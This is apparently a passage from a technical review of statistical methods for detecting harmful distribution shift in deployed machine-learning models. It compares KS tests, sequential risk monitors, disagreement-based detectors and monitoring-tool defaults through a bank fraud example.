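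One way to improve a drift score is to give more weight to the features that matter most to the model. Soukup, Plny and colleagues (2025), in *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark*, compute

S = Σ wᵢ sᵢ,

where sᵢ is the drift in feature i and wᵢ is the feature's importance to the model, with the importances adding up to 1. If a feature with importance 0.1 has a KS distance of 0.30 and one with importance 0.9 has a distance of 0.05, S is 0.075, whereas the unweighted average is 0.175. This reduces the influence of irrelevant features. But S, like the KS distance itself, does not indicate whether a shift will raise or lower accuracy.

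Soukup and colleagues applied the method to a year of internet traffic. A classifier that they retrained after each alarm did better than one they never retrained, as they expected for data covering such a long period. This result, like those of Rocha and Braghetto's retraining experiments, does not establish that the alarms came at the right times.

### What benchmarks of drift detectors measure

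Recent benchmarks mostly measure whether detectors find a change, not whether the change reduces accuracy. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets. They first shuffled each dataset to remove any existing drift, then inserted a change at a known point, for example by permuting features or altering the class proportions. They counted an alarm as correct if it came within a set time of the change.

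Most of the detectors track a model's errors and so need labels. Cerqueira and colleagues class ABCD, one of the three best, among the methods that monitor features. They note that such methods rely on the assumption that drift in the features indicates a possible loss of performance. Their evaluation does not test this assumption, because a detector scores the same for finding a harmless change as for finding a harmful one. Since they removed the natural drift, the results also do not show how often an alarm on a real stream would be worth acting on.

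Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, argue that only losses of performance require action, so a detector should ignore improvements. All ten of their detectors monitor a classifier's errors, which the bank cannot do until its labels arrive. But one of their results also matters for monitoring without labels. They compared three detectors on the same artificial stream, using a score that rises with faster detection and fewer false alarms. The detector DDM came first (29.6) when it monitored a naive Bayes classifier but last (1.1) when it monitored a decision tree. A benchmark that uses one model may therefore be a poor guide to which detector suits another model.

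*When to Trust a PFN* came closer to the bank's question, because it compared label-free detectors with measured changes in accuracy.

### When confidence misleads

Confidence estimates are expressed as accuracy, but they can be badly wrong without any visible sign. Suppose thieves learn to imitate ordinary grocery shopping, and the true probability that payment A is fraudulent rises from 2% to 30%. The payment looks the same, so the model still gives it a 2% probability. The estimated accuracy remains 82.6%, while the expected accuracy falls to 77%. Reweighting cannot help, because the inputs have not changed. Białek and colleagues state that PAPE does not work under concept shift. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) gives a similar warning about calibrated confidence, although the method tracked changes in F1 when the mix of objects in a sky survey shifted.

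Garg and colleagues prove that no method can estimate accuracy under every kind of shift. The earlier fraud example shows why. There, a doubling of fraud raised large foreign payments from 5.45% to 5.9% of the total. Covariate shift could cause the same rise if customers travelled more but the fraud rate within each type of payment stayed the same. Suppose the model's only input is whether a payment is large and foreign, and it flags every payment that is. The frauds it misses would make up 1% of all payments if fraud had doubled, but 0.5% if customers had travelled more. The model's inputs and outputs have the same distribution in both cases, so the bank cannot tell from them which shift occurred.

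Every estimator therefore relies on an assumption about what has stayed the same. PAPE assumes covariate shift. In *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022) allow the labels and a few features to shift together. This assumption is less restrictive but still rules out many changes.

Even if the relation between inputs and labels is stable, the model's confidence may be miscalibrated on the new data. Białek and colleagues prove that the error of their accuracy estimate cannot exceed the average calibration error on the current window, but measuring that calibration error requires current labels. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes the same limit in monitoring safety classifiers, where calibration must be assumed between one set of labels and the next.

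The assumption is weakest for unfamiliar inputs. PAPE's weights are undefined for inputs that never occur in the reference data, and a model can assign high confidence to wrong predictions on them. Guillory and colleagues included ImageNet-A in their tests, a set of natural photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong. On this set, the accuracy estimate from average confidence was off by 48 percentage points, and the estimate from the difference of confidences was off by 39.

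Rare classes also make a network harder to recalibrate. Temperature scaling, a common method, divides the network's raw scores by a single number, chosen so that average confidence matches accuracy on the reference sample. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* that models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones, and a single number cannot correct both errors.

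Suppose 90% of a model's predictions are of a common class, with an average confidence of 96% and an accuracy of 95%. The other 10% are of a rare class, with an average confidence of 71% and an accuracy of 80%. Overall confidence and accuracy are both 93.5%, so the model seems well calibrated. If the rare class grows to 40% of predictions, the accuracy estimated from average confidence falls to 86%, while the true accuracy is 89%. Li and colleagues fit a separate correction for each class. In tests covering 6,572 settings, this and other improvements reduced the estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks. The corrections still come from reference labels, so they can also become outdated.

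### From many datasets to one alarm

A drift score that correlates strongly with accuracy across datasets may still be of little use for a single decision. Suppose the correlation is linear, at −0.91, and the datasets' accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The score explains 83% of the variance, but the datasets still scatter around the line with a standard deviation of about six points. For any one dataset, the true accuracy could be 12 points above or below the prediction. A bank with a tolerance of two points could not act on such a prediction. If the bank's daily accuracies differ by only a point or two, the same scatter would hide almost any relationship between the score and accuracy.

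The relationship may also change with the type of shift. Garg and colleagues used labelled data from familiar subgroups to fit a line that predicts accuracy from the difference of confidences. On new subgroups, its predictions were still off by 13.3 points on average, compared with 24.4 points without fitting. A bank that learned from several Decembers how drift relates to accuracy could misjudge accuracy just as badly in the first month of a new kind of fraud.

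A KS alarm is less informative than the scores in these studies, because with large samples it does not distinguish a tiny shift from a large one.

The bank can still use a correlation to decide which windows to label first, if new shifts resemble those in the study. The most relevant evidence would come from the bank's own model and past windows, once their labels had arrived. Twelve monthly windows would be too few to establish much, because even an observed correlation of −0.6 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.9 to nearly zero.

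## Statistical tests for harmful shift

The KS test flags harmless shifts because its null hypothesis is that the distribution has not changed. A test avoids this if its null hypothesis is that the model's performance has fallen by no more than a tolerance ε. Such a test needs some information about the model's errors, which can come from labels, a second model, or an assumption about what has stayed the same.

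### Two null hypotheses

Let F and G be the old and new distributions of a feature, and R_old and R_new the model's old and new risk.

| | KS test | Test for harmful shift |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | F = G | R_new ≤ R_old + ε |
| Alternative | F ≠ G | R_new > R_old + ε |
| Data | Inputs | Labelled predictions |
| Harmless shift in the feature, very large samples | Alarm almost certain | Alarm with probability at most α |
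| Harmful shift with unchanged inputs, very large samples | Alarm with probability at most α | Alarm almost certain |

Suppose payments become 5% larger, the model's error rate rises from 5% to 6%, and the bank tolerates a rise of up to two percentage points. With enough data, a KS test will almost certainly raise an alarm. In a test for harmful shift, more labelled payments make it clearer that the rise is about one point, which is within the tolerance. If the error rate had risen to 10%, more labels would make a correct alarm more likely.

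### Bounds that stay valid at every check

Podkopaev and Ramdas built a monitor on the second pair of hypotheses. It has three steps:

1. From labelled reference data, compute an upper confidence bound U on the old risk. The probability that the true risk is above U is at most δ_S.
2. As new labels arrive, compute a lower bound L_t on the average risk since monitoring began. The probability that L_t is *ever* above the true average is at most δ_T.
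3. Raise an alarm when L_t > U + ε.

When the true risk is within the tolerance, an alarm can occur only if at least one of the two bounds is wrong, which has probability at most δ_S + δ_T. If that sum is 0.05, the bank has at most a 5% chance of ever getting an alarm while performance is acceptable, however often it checks. But with a daily KS test, false alarms keep accumulating.

An ordinary confidence bound would not work in the second step, because it is valid only at a sample size chosen in advance. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated yes-or-no observations with a true mean of 0.6 and recomputed an ordinary 90% lower bound as the data arrived. The bound had soon been wrong at least once in more than 10% of runs.

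One way to get a bound that stays valid is to imagine a gambler who starts with one euro and bets that the true error rate is above 7.6%. Each error multiplies the gambler's money by 1.277, and each correct prediction multiplies it by 0.977. If the true rate is exactly 7.6%, these factors average 1, so the gambler has no advantage. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the money ever reaches 40 euros is then at most 1/40, or 0.025. If it does reach 40 euros, the bank can rule out an error rate of 7.6% or less. The lower bound is the smallest rate that bets of this kind against different rates have not yet ruled out.

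### A worked example

Suppose the bank's model made 500 errors on 10,000 labelled reference payments, an error rate of 5%. The bank sets ε to 2 percentage points and δ_S and δ_T to 0.025 each. The Chernoff bound, a standard bound for proportions, gives U = 5.6%, so the alarm threshold, U + ε, is 7.6%.

The bank checks after every 1,000 new labels. For simplicity, it uses the same kind of bound again and divides δ_T among the checks, with the i-th check getting 1/i² as much as the first.

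| New labelled payments | Lower bound if 6% are errors | Lower bound if 10% are errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.1% | 7.5% |
| 2,000 | 4.4% | 7.9% (alarm) |
| 100,000 | 5.6% | 9.5% (alarm) |

If the true rate is 10%, the bank gets an alarm after 2,000 labels. If it is 6%, the lower bound approaches 6% but never reaches the threshold. Betting is more efficient than dividing δ_T among the checks, as Podkopaev and Ramdas also found in simulations. With the stakes above, the gambler would typically reach 40 euros after about 1,000 payments if the true rate were 10%.

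The size of the reference sample limits what the bank can detect. A true rate of 7.5% is half a percentage point above the tolerance but still below the threshold of 7.6%, so no number of new labels would reliably cause an alarm. With 100,000 reference payments, the threshold falls to 7.2%, and the bank would need roughly 200,000 new labels to raise an alarm.

The model's error rate may exceed the tolerance even if there is no alarm. For example, if the model is wrong on 6% of the first 2,000 payments, its true error rate could be as high as about 8%.

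### What the guarantee requires

Podkopaev and Ramdas require independent observations and a loss with a known maximum, but they do not assume covariate shift, label shift or any other particular kind of change. The bank's cost of 100 for a missed fraud meets the second requirement, though the bounds widen as the range of possible losses grows. The labels can arrive late, but this delays the alarm. They must also be representative. If the bank learns the truth only about payments that customers dispute, it will overestimate the error rate.

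The monitor tracks average risk since it started, so a long period of good performance can hide a recent decline. Suppose the error rate is 5% for the first 10,000 payments and then jumps to 10%. The average passes 7% only after another 6,667 payments.

To react faster, the bank can start a new test at every payment and raise an alarm when any test does. False alarms will then eventually occur, but the average wait for one is at least 1/δ payments, where δ is the error probability of each test. With δ = 0.05 that is only 20 payments, so the bank would need a far smaller δ. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies a related method to harmful shifts and shows that the expected delay is shorter when the increase in risk is larger.

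In experiments on altered handwritten digits, Podkopaev and Ramdas set a tolerance of ten percentage points and supplied labelled images in batches of 50. Of the alterations they show, which include motion blur and zigzag lines, only moving the digits within the frame was consistently harmful, though to a person it is arguably the mildest change. On colour photographs with three levels of artificial fog, they monitored a model that outputs a set of possible labels, and counted a prediction as wrong if the set omitted the true label. With a tolerance of five points, only the thickest fog consistently caused an alarm. They did not run KS tests on these images, so the experiments do not measure how many unnecessary alarms the method would avoid.

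### Adding a second model's labels

When labels are scarce, a second model can approximately label the remaining inputs. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) correct these approximate labels with a small sample of true ones.

Suppose the bank has 1,500 payments without true labels. Judged by the second model's labels, the fraud model is wrong on 12% of them. On another 100 payments with true labels, the fraud model is wrong on 9%, but the second model's labels would put the figure at 11%. They overstate the error by two points there, so the corrected estimate is

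12% + (9% − 11%) = 10%.

This estimate is right on average however bad the second model is, because the model's mistakes affect both groups of payments equally and cancel. This holds only if the truly labelled payments are a random sample of current ones. A good second model makes the estimate more precise, because its labels and the true labels tend to agree on which payments in the small sample were errors. Zhang and colleagues use these estimates in Podkopaev and Ramdas's procedure and keep its guarantee. They also set the second model's weight using only past data, so a poor model gets little weight.

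In the experiments, each time step brought one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs. When an image classifier was given increasingly noisy photographs, its true risk passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, the method using only labels did so at about step 800, and a monitor that used no labels never did. When a small language model answered increasingly difficult questions, its risk passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the method using only labels did so at about step 530.

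These gains are modest, at 40 labels saved out of 800 and 30 out of 530. Zhang and colleagues also allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25%, and a stricter limit would make both methods slower. A better second model helps more. When GPT-4.1 labelled the answers, the alarm for the language model came at about step 450. However, the corrected estimates can range more widely than true error rates, which widens the bounds. Zhang and colleagues show that the method is faster than labels alone only if the gain in precision outweighs this widening.

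### Separating concept shift from covariate shift

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, test a third null hypothesis, that P(Y|X) is unchanged and the inputs have shifted only as an estimated density ratio describes. An alarm means that P(Y|X) has changed or that the inputs have shifted in a way the ratio does not capture.

The method needs labels because it scores each new observation by how wrong the prediction was. It then computes the share of earlier scores that are higher. If nothing has changed, these shares, called conformal p-values, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The method places hypothetical bets against an even spread and raises an alarm when the winnings reach a set level. In the standard version, any change in the distribution of scores can cause an alarm, even if the predictions have improved. WATCH gives more weight to earlier observations that resemble the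 new inputs, so the p-values stay evenly spread under a covariate shift that it has estimated correctly.

A second betting test uses only the inputs. If only this test raises an alarm, the shift is a mild covariate shift. If both tests raise an alarm, the inputs have shifted too far for reweighting to work. If only the first does, Prinster and colleagues diagnose a concept shift.

They tested a mild covariate shift on a survey of medical spending, with 3,000 observations and a change after the 500th. The model's prediction intervals continued to contain the true value at least 90% of the time. The standard method raised unnecessary alarms, but WATCH did not. WATCH also detected concept shifts much faster than Podkopaev and Ramdas's test with a tolerance of zero:

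| Data | WATCH, average delay | Podkopaev and Ramdas, average delay |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 observations | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 |

WATCH is faster partly because it needs evidence only that the distribution of errors has changed, while the other test needs evidence that average risk has increased. WATCH also has no tolerance, and it can bet on unusually high p-values as well as low ones, so a concept shift that improves predictions could cause an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas had already criticised the standard version on similar grounds. In their simulations, it behaved much the same during a slow harmless drift as during a slow harmful one.

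The large-sample problem can also return, because no estimated density ratio is exactly right. The null hypothesis of Prinster and colleagues is therefore never exactly true, and in principle, with enough data, a small estimation error could trigger an alarm. Early versions of the paper left out a necessary assumption, that a shift may depend on which values came before but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues have since added it, and it holds automatically under their covariate-shift hypothesis.

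Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, measures the two kinds of shift separately. Oda calls covariate shift "virtual drift" and concept shift "real drift". Let Z record whether an observation comes from the reference sample or the current window, and let I be mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reveals about another. Then

I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y|X).

Oda estimates the terms by training one classifier to predict the window from the inputs and another to predict it from the inputs and labels together. If adding the labels does not improve the prediction, P(Y|X) has probably not changed. If the inputs alone almost always predict the window correctly, the two samples barely overlap, and the monitor reports them as incomparable because they share too few similar inputs to compare the labels.

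Oda tested the method on four kinds of artificial stream, with ten random seeds for each kind and 20,000 observations per stream. It made no false alarms, missed no shifts and named every shift correctly, though with only 40 runs the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%. A detector that used only inputs missed every pure concept shift. Oda also ran a rewritten version of WATCH, not the original software, on the same streams. This version detected one sharp concept shift after 34 to 51 observations, whereas Oda's monitor had delays of 500 to 1,650. But it missed three of five milder concept shifts after Oda adjusted it to avoid false alarms.

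The diagnosis can save labels. On the stream with covariate shift, retraining used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy only from 89.4% to 89.6%. On the two streams with concept shift, it raised accuracy from 86.7% to 91.7% and from 60.4% to 86.2%. When Oda delayed the labels by 1,000 observations, concept shifts took 1,000 observations longer to detect, but covariate shift took no longer because detecting it requires no labels.

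However, the kind of shift is not enough to determine whether it is harmful. Oda recommends keeping the model after a covariate shift because the model is still correct for each input. That was nearly true of the artificial stream, but some other covariate shifts make models less accurate, and retraining does not always help after a concept shift.

### Predicting errors without labels

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapted Podkopaev and Ramdas's test to work without new labels. They train a second model on labelled data to predict the first model's errors, and flag inputs that score above a chosen cut-off as likely errors. They then track the share of flagged inputs.

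Suppose the bank's model errs on 5% of reference payments. The second model flags 4% of payments, with real errors making up 3.2 points and correct predictions 0.8 points. Later it flags 9%. If wrongly flagged payments are still at most 0.8% of all payments, at least 8.2% of payments are now errors. Ignoring the margins for sampling error, this exceeds the 7% limit and triggers an alarm.

The guarantee against false alarms depends on the share of wrongly flagged inputs not rising, which the bank cannot check without labels. If customers started to make more payments that look difficult but that the model classifies correctly, the flagged share would rise to 9% without any increase in errors. Amoukou and colleagues found that the assumption held in about half of their experiments. In the rest, the wrongly flagged share usually rose by less than one percentage point. They consider this very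 small, but a one-point rise would use up half of the bank's two-point tolerance.

Most of the experiments used a version of the test that compares the 8.2% with the 3.2% of reference payments that were correctly flagged as errors. This version detects more shifts, but it tests a slightly different hypothesis, because the second model may flag a larger share of the errors even if the total number of errors stays the same.

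They created 7,273 shifts in four tabular datasets by leaving certain groups out of the training data and reintroducing them later. The method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were for harmless shifts. Averaging the predicted errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were for harmless shifts. The number of harmful shifts depended heavily on how harm was defined. With true labels and zero tolerance, the test found an increase in average error in 1,218 cases, but an increase in the share of large errors in 2,971.

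The results were weaker on natural shifts. Amoukou and colleagues trained a model to predict high incomes in each US state from 2014 census data, then applied it to other states and to data up to 2018. Only 1.9% of alarms were unnecessary, but the method missed about half of the harmful shifts.

### Classifiers that try to disagree

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) presents Detectron, a method that looks for inputs for which the training data do not determine the prediction. It trains new classifiers to agree with the deployed model on the training data but disagree with it as often as possible on the new inputs. These classifiers can disagree freely on unfamiliar inputs, but they can hardly disagree on inputs that resemble the training data without also making mistakes on the training data.

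The procedure is:

1. Train a classifier of the same type as the deployed model, with a small reward for each disagreement on the m new inputs. The reward is 1/(m + 1) of the reward for a correct answer on the training data, so disagreeing on every new input is worth less than one correct training answer.
2. Remove the inputs on which it disagreed, and train another classifier on the rest. Repeat up to five times.
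3. Compute the share of new inputs on which any of the classifiers disagreed.
4. Repeat the whole process 100 times with unseen reference inputs in place of the new ones. Raise an alarm if the disagreement on the new inputs exceeds 95% of these results.

A second version uses a KS test to compare the classifiers' average uncertainty about new and reference inputs. Ginsberg and colleagues compared both versions with black-box shift detection, which runs KS tests on the deployed model's output probabilities. They used newly collected photographs, tissue slides from other hospitals and heart-disease records from several countries. The table gives the share of 100 test sets in which each method detected the shift, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

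| Data | New inputs | KS tests on outputs | Detectron, disagreement | Detectron, uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 10 | 7% | 37% | 35% |
| Photographs | 50 | 12% | 83% | 92% |
| Tissue slides | 10 | 16% | 97% | 97% |
| Tissue slides | 50 | 87% | 96% | 100% |
| Heart disease | 10 | 13% | 24% | 45% |
| Heart disease | 50 | 46% | 82% | 100% |

Detectron is clearly more sensitive in small samples. For the heart-disease records, part of the difference may come from the models, because Detectron used decision trees and the KS tests used a neural network.

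The experiments do not show that Detectron ignores harmless shifts. Performance dropped in all three datasets, so a detector that flagged every shift would have scored perfectly. The null hypothesis in the experiments was that the old and new distributions are the same, and the theorem behind the method proves only that unusually high disagreement implies a covariate shift.

Amoukou and colleagues describe a case in which Detectron would raise an unnecessary alarm. The deployed model is perfect, and the inputs move into a region that is missing from the training data but where the model is still always right. Another classifier can fit the training data equally well and give different answers in that region, so disagreement between the two rises.

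They also compared Detectron with their own method on health-survey data. With at least 2,000 new inputs, Detectron detected 96% to 98% of harmful shifts, but about 60% of its alarms were unnecessary. Their method detected 40% with 2,000 inputs and 74% with 8,593, and at most 4% of its alarms were unnecessary. The comparison is in doubt because Detectron raised an alarm in 1,126 of 1,700 cases (66%) with 100 new inputs and supposedly no shift. Its calibration should keep that figure near 5%, so the new inputs probably differed from the calibration data, or the calibration went wrong.

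Detectron trains new classifiers for every batch, which requires the original training data. D3M, by Nguyen and colleagues, also relies on disagreement but needs no training data after deployment. Under certain assumptions, it rarely raises false alarms for shifts that leave performance intact and reliably detects those that reduce it. Its detection rates varied more from run to run, so it requires more careful tuning.

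### Why labels are sometimes indispensable

No test without labels can detect every harmful concept shift. If the distribution of inputs stays the same, so does the distribution of the model's outputs. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate will then detect the shift at most 5% of the time, whether the model's error rate has risen to 10% or to 60%, and more unlabeled data would not help. This limit applies to the KS test, Detectron, and Amoukou and colleagues' error predictor.

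The same change in the inputs can be harmful or harmless. For example, large foreign payments can become more common because of more fraud or more travel. A test that uses only the inputs is equally likely to raise an alarm in either case, so if it reliably detects the harmful change, it must also raise alarms about the harmless one.

Ginsberg and colleagues conclude that covariate shift is the only kind identifiable without labels. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) notes that other kinds are detectable when users can make assumptions. For example, if the shift is pure label shift, a rise in the share of flagged payments indicates more fraud, but the bank would need labels to confirm that the shift is of this kind.

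## Designing a monitor around these findings

A KS test on the inputs needs no labels and almost no compute, while a test for reduced accuracy needs either labels or an assumption that the bank can't check. Most teams will want both kinds of test, so they have to decide how large a change in the inputs should trigger an alarm and how many predictions to label.

### Alert fatigue

*Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Shankar and Parameswaran, 2021) describes teams that compute a KS statistic for every feature and get thousands of results. When an alert reports that a few of a thousand features have shifted significantly, an engineer has no obvious next step, because the alert doesn't show whether accuracy has fallen. On large datasets such alerts can arrive constantly, and people stop responding to them (alert fatigue). This is a vision paper arguing for a new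 kind of tool, and it does not measure the problem.

Naveed and colleagues found that software now does most of the observing and alerting, but people still do much of the configuring, investigating and responding. Every unnecessary alarm therefore takes up somebody's time. Solozobov warns that alarms about harmless shifts erode trust in the monitor and can lead to needless retraining.

### What the tools do by default

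Suppose the bank uses a second model to sort card payments into spending categories, such as groceries and travel, for its customers' statements. The model handles 100,000 payments a day, uses 40 numeric features and is 92% accurate. Each day the bank compares the payments with a reference sample of the same size.

With a Bonferroni correction, each feature's significance level is 0.05/40 = 0.00125, for which c(α) is 1.92. A feature causes an alarm when

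D > 1.92 · √(2/100,000) ≈ 0.0086.

For a normally distributed feature, this is a shift in the mean of about 0.02 standard deviations. By default, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov detector in Seldon's Alibi Detect (*alibi_detect.cd.ks*) uses this rule, with a significance level of 0.05 and a Bonferroni correction.

Other tools avoid p-values when samples are large. According to Evidently AI's *Customize Data Drift*, its library runs a KS test at the 5% level on numeric features only for samples of up to 1,000. For larger samples, it uses the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, and reports drift when this reaches 0.1 standard deviations of the reference sample. Amazon's SageMaker Model Monitor uses the KS distance itself, without a p-value. AWS's *Schema for Constraints (constraints.json file)* gives a default limit of 0.1.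 The KSWIN detector in scikit-multiflow instead tests small samples. It keeps only the last 100 observations and compares the latest 30 with 30 drawn at random from the rest, at a level of 0.005.

| Default rule | Samples | Shift in a normal feature's mean that triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Seldon, with 40 features | 100,000 each | 0.02 SD |
| Evidently AI, small data | 1,000 each | 0.15 SD |
| Evidently AI, larger data | 100,000 each | 0.1 SD |
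| AWS | 100,000 each | 0.25 SD |
| scikit-multiflow, latest 30 against 30 earlier ones | 30 each | about 1.2 SD |

If all payments rise by 5% (0.05 standard deviations), Seldon's default sends the bank an alarm every day, while the large-sample defaults of Evidently AI and AWS send none. None of these rules uses the model's errors, so they differ only in which changes they report.

The way a tool combines results across features matters as much. By default, Evidently AI flags a whole dataset as drifted when half of its columns have drifted. This prevents a few chance results from triggering a general alarm, but the dataset still counts as stable if one of the 40 features breaks completely. Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning instead emails the user when any measure exceeds its threshold.

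Azure's ready-made setup also uses recent production data as the reference, which can hide slow change. If the average payment rises by 0.02 standard deviations a week, each week differs from the one before by a KS distance of only 0.008. After a year the total shift exceeds one standard deviation, but the weekly distance has stayed far below AWS's limit of 0.1. Comparing each week with a fixed reference sample would reveal the shift.

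### Requiring a minimum distance

The simplest way to avoid alerts on tiny shifts is to require a minimum D as well as a small p-value. Suppose the bank sets the minimum at 0.05. In its samples of 100,000, any gap that large is significant, so an alert depends only on the minimum. With 1,000 payments in each sample, D must exceed 0.086 to be significant after correction, so an alert depends only on the p-value. The p-value is still necessary in small samples, because with 100 values in each, an unchanged feature exceeds AWS's limit of 0.1 more than half the time. AWS offers a "robust" version based on the KS test for this reason.

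Setting a minimum distance also causes a monitor to miss harmful shifts with a small D, such as the sudden rise in whole-euro payments that raised an error rate from 2.5% to 26%. D measures only the largest gap. NannyML's *Choosing Univariate Drift Detection Methods* gives an example of a two-peaked distribution where D is the same whether one peak moves or both do. If an earlier, harmless change has already moved one peak, a team that watches D may not notice when the other moves. NannyML recommends the Wasserstein or Jensen–Shannon distance for numeric features. In that example, the Wasserstein distance increases when the second peak moves, but a single extreme value can also inflate it.

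A more rigorous version of the same remedy changes the null hypothesis from "the distributions are the same" to "the true KS distance is at most Δ". This test relies on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which guarantees with probability at least 1 − a that the cumulative curve of a sample of size n is everywhere within √(ln(2/a)/(2n)) of the true curve. The observed D can exceed the true distance by at most the sum of the errors in the two curves. To test 40 features at an overall level of 5%, the bank sets a to 0.05/80, because each feature has two curves.

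| Payments in each sample | Largest combined error | Alarm when observed D exceeds (Δ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.127 | 0.177 |
| 10,000 | 0.040 | 0.090 |
| 100,000 | 0.013 | 0.063 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004 | 0.054 |

As the samples grow, this threshold approaches 0.05 instead of zero, so more data no longer trigger alarms about ever smaller shifts. The inequality is conservative, and the test misses many moderate shifts in small windows. The bank must also choose Δ, and no value of Δ corresponds to a fixed loss of accuracy.

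### Learning the threshold from ordinary days

The bank can check how much its data normally vary instead of picking Δ. NannyML offers thresholds three standard deviations above and below the mean of a measure across past batches.

Suppose, as before, that weather and paydays move the average log payment by about 0.05 standard deviations from day to day, in either direction. If the reference sample covers several months, the daily KS distance averages about 0.016, with a standard deviation of 0.012. The threshold of three standard deviations above the average is therefore about 0.052, and ordinary days exceed it about three times a year. The corrected KS threshold of 0.0086 would cause an alarm for that feature alone on about two days in three.

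If each of the 40 features raised three alarms a year, the bank would still have too many. It can instead record the largest of the 40 distances on each past day and set one threshold that few of those daily maximums exceeded. Unlike a Bonferroni correction, this method accounts for the way features often move together.

If the model was already failing on some of the days used to set this threshold, the bank will treat that failure as normal. It should therefore use days whose labels have since arrived, so it can check the model's accuracy on them. If the history doesn't include a December, the monitor will also raise alarms every December.

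Simulation can help when the history is too short. The *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* study monitored two commercial chest X-ray systems at British hospitals. For each finding, such as a suspected fracture, the researchers used patients' ages and sexes to predict how often the system should report it. They then simulated 5,000 histories without any change and set the alarm limit so that only about 5% would cross it. Because this limit covers the whole study period, repeated checks don't accumulate false alarms the way daily KS tests do. The researchers set the monitor to look for a doubling or halving of the odds of a positive result.

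### Fixed windows and shrinking samples

The KS threshold depends on sample size, so the p-values from a quiet Sunday and a busy Friday are not comparable. Testing the same number of payments every day makes them comparable. It can also imitate a minimum distance, since with 40 features, samples of about 2,950 payments put the corrected threshold at 0.05. But the bank would then discard 97% of the day's payments, and its estimate of such a gap would be uncertain by about 0.026 in either direction, compared with 0.0045 if it used them all.

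If the bank considers a KS distance of 0.02 too small to matter, it can set Δ above 0.02 and keep all its data instead of shrinking the sample until the alarms stop. The 5% rise in payments, which produces that distance, is always significant in samples of 100,000 and rarely in samples of 1,000, but the sample size affects neither the payments nor the model's accuracy. A smaller sample also hides harmful shifts of the same size, and two random subsamples from the same day can give opposite results. With either approach, the bank still doesn't know whether the model has become less accurate.

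### Choosing what to test

Testing fewer features reduces the number of alarms. According to Microsoft, Azure lets users monitor only the most important features. DataRobot plots each feature's population stability index against its importance to the model, so an engineer can start with features that score high on both.

This approach has a weakness because DataRobot calculates importance from the training data. Suppose nearly all payments were in euros when the bank trained its model. The currency feature could do little to help separate the training examples, so its importance is close to zero. If many payments in Swedish kronor then arrive and the model starts failing, the shift in currency is the best clue to why. Importance is therefore better suited to ranking alarms for investigation than to choosing which features to ignore.

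Tests on the model's outputs are a useful addition, within the limits already described. They need no importance scores, since a change in an input affects the outputs only if the model responds to it. They also replace 40 tests with one per class.

When samples are large, correcting for repeated testing raises the threshold on D only slightly. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year to 5%, the bank can divide α by 365 as well as by 40, which raises the threshold from 0.0086 to 0.0115. Because the increase is so small, the correction removes few alarms about real but harmless shifts.

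### Detecting a change, then testing performance

All these remedies make input alarms rarer or more orderly, but they leave out the model's errors. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose a design with two stages:

1. Test whether the data have changed.
2. If they have, test whether performance has fallen by more than a set tolerance.

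If performance has fallen too far, the team identifies which patients are most affected, collects more labels for them and recalibrates the model. Dolin and colleagues also describe a test against a fixed minimum, which matters when a team resets its baseline. If the spending model loses 1.5 points of accuracy a year and the bank compares each year only with the previous one, the measured loss never exceeds a two-point tolerance, even though accuracy falls from 92% to 86% in four years. A test against a fixed minimum of 90% would detect the decline in the second year.

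The design tests for change and for harm separately, which is its main advantage over a KS alarm alone. However, it saves labels only if the first stage is selective. With 100,000 payments a day, an ordinary KS test will send nearly every day to the second stage. If the first stage uses only inputs, a concept shift with unchanged inputs never reaches the second. Dolin and colleagues include a test for concept shift in the first stage, but that test also needs labels. Requiring two significant results also lowers the power. If each stage detects a harmful shift 80% of the time, independently of the other, the two together detect it only 64% of the time.

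Another proposal is to test whether the joint distribution of the inputs and the correctness of the predictions has changed. This can reveal a drop in accuracy for one group of patients when average accuracy is stable. But that joint distribution changes whenever the inputs do, so with enough data the test will flag harmless shifts, as the KS test does. Testing for a change in the error rate within chosen groups avoids this problem.

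### AEGIS and the share of drifted features

*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) combines a KS monitor with performance checks in one system for medical models that a manufacturer regularly retrains. For each new batch of patients, the system decides whether to approve the retrained model and whether to raise an alarm about the one in use.

The monitor's drift score is the share of features whose KS test is significant after a Bonferroni correction. A score between 0.30 and 0.70 counts as minor drift, and the new model gets only conditional approval. The monitor raises an alarm if the score is above 0.90, if the released model's performance on the new batch is below a set minimum, or if that performance has dropped by more than a set tolerance.

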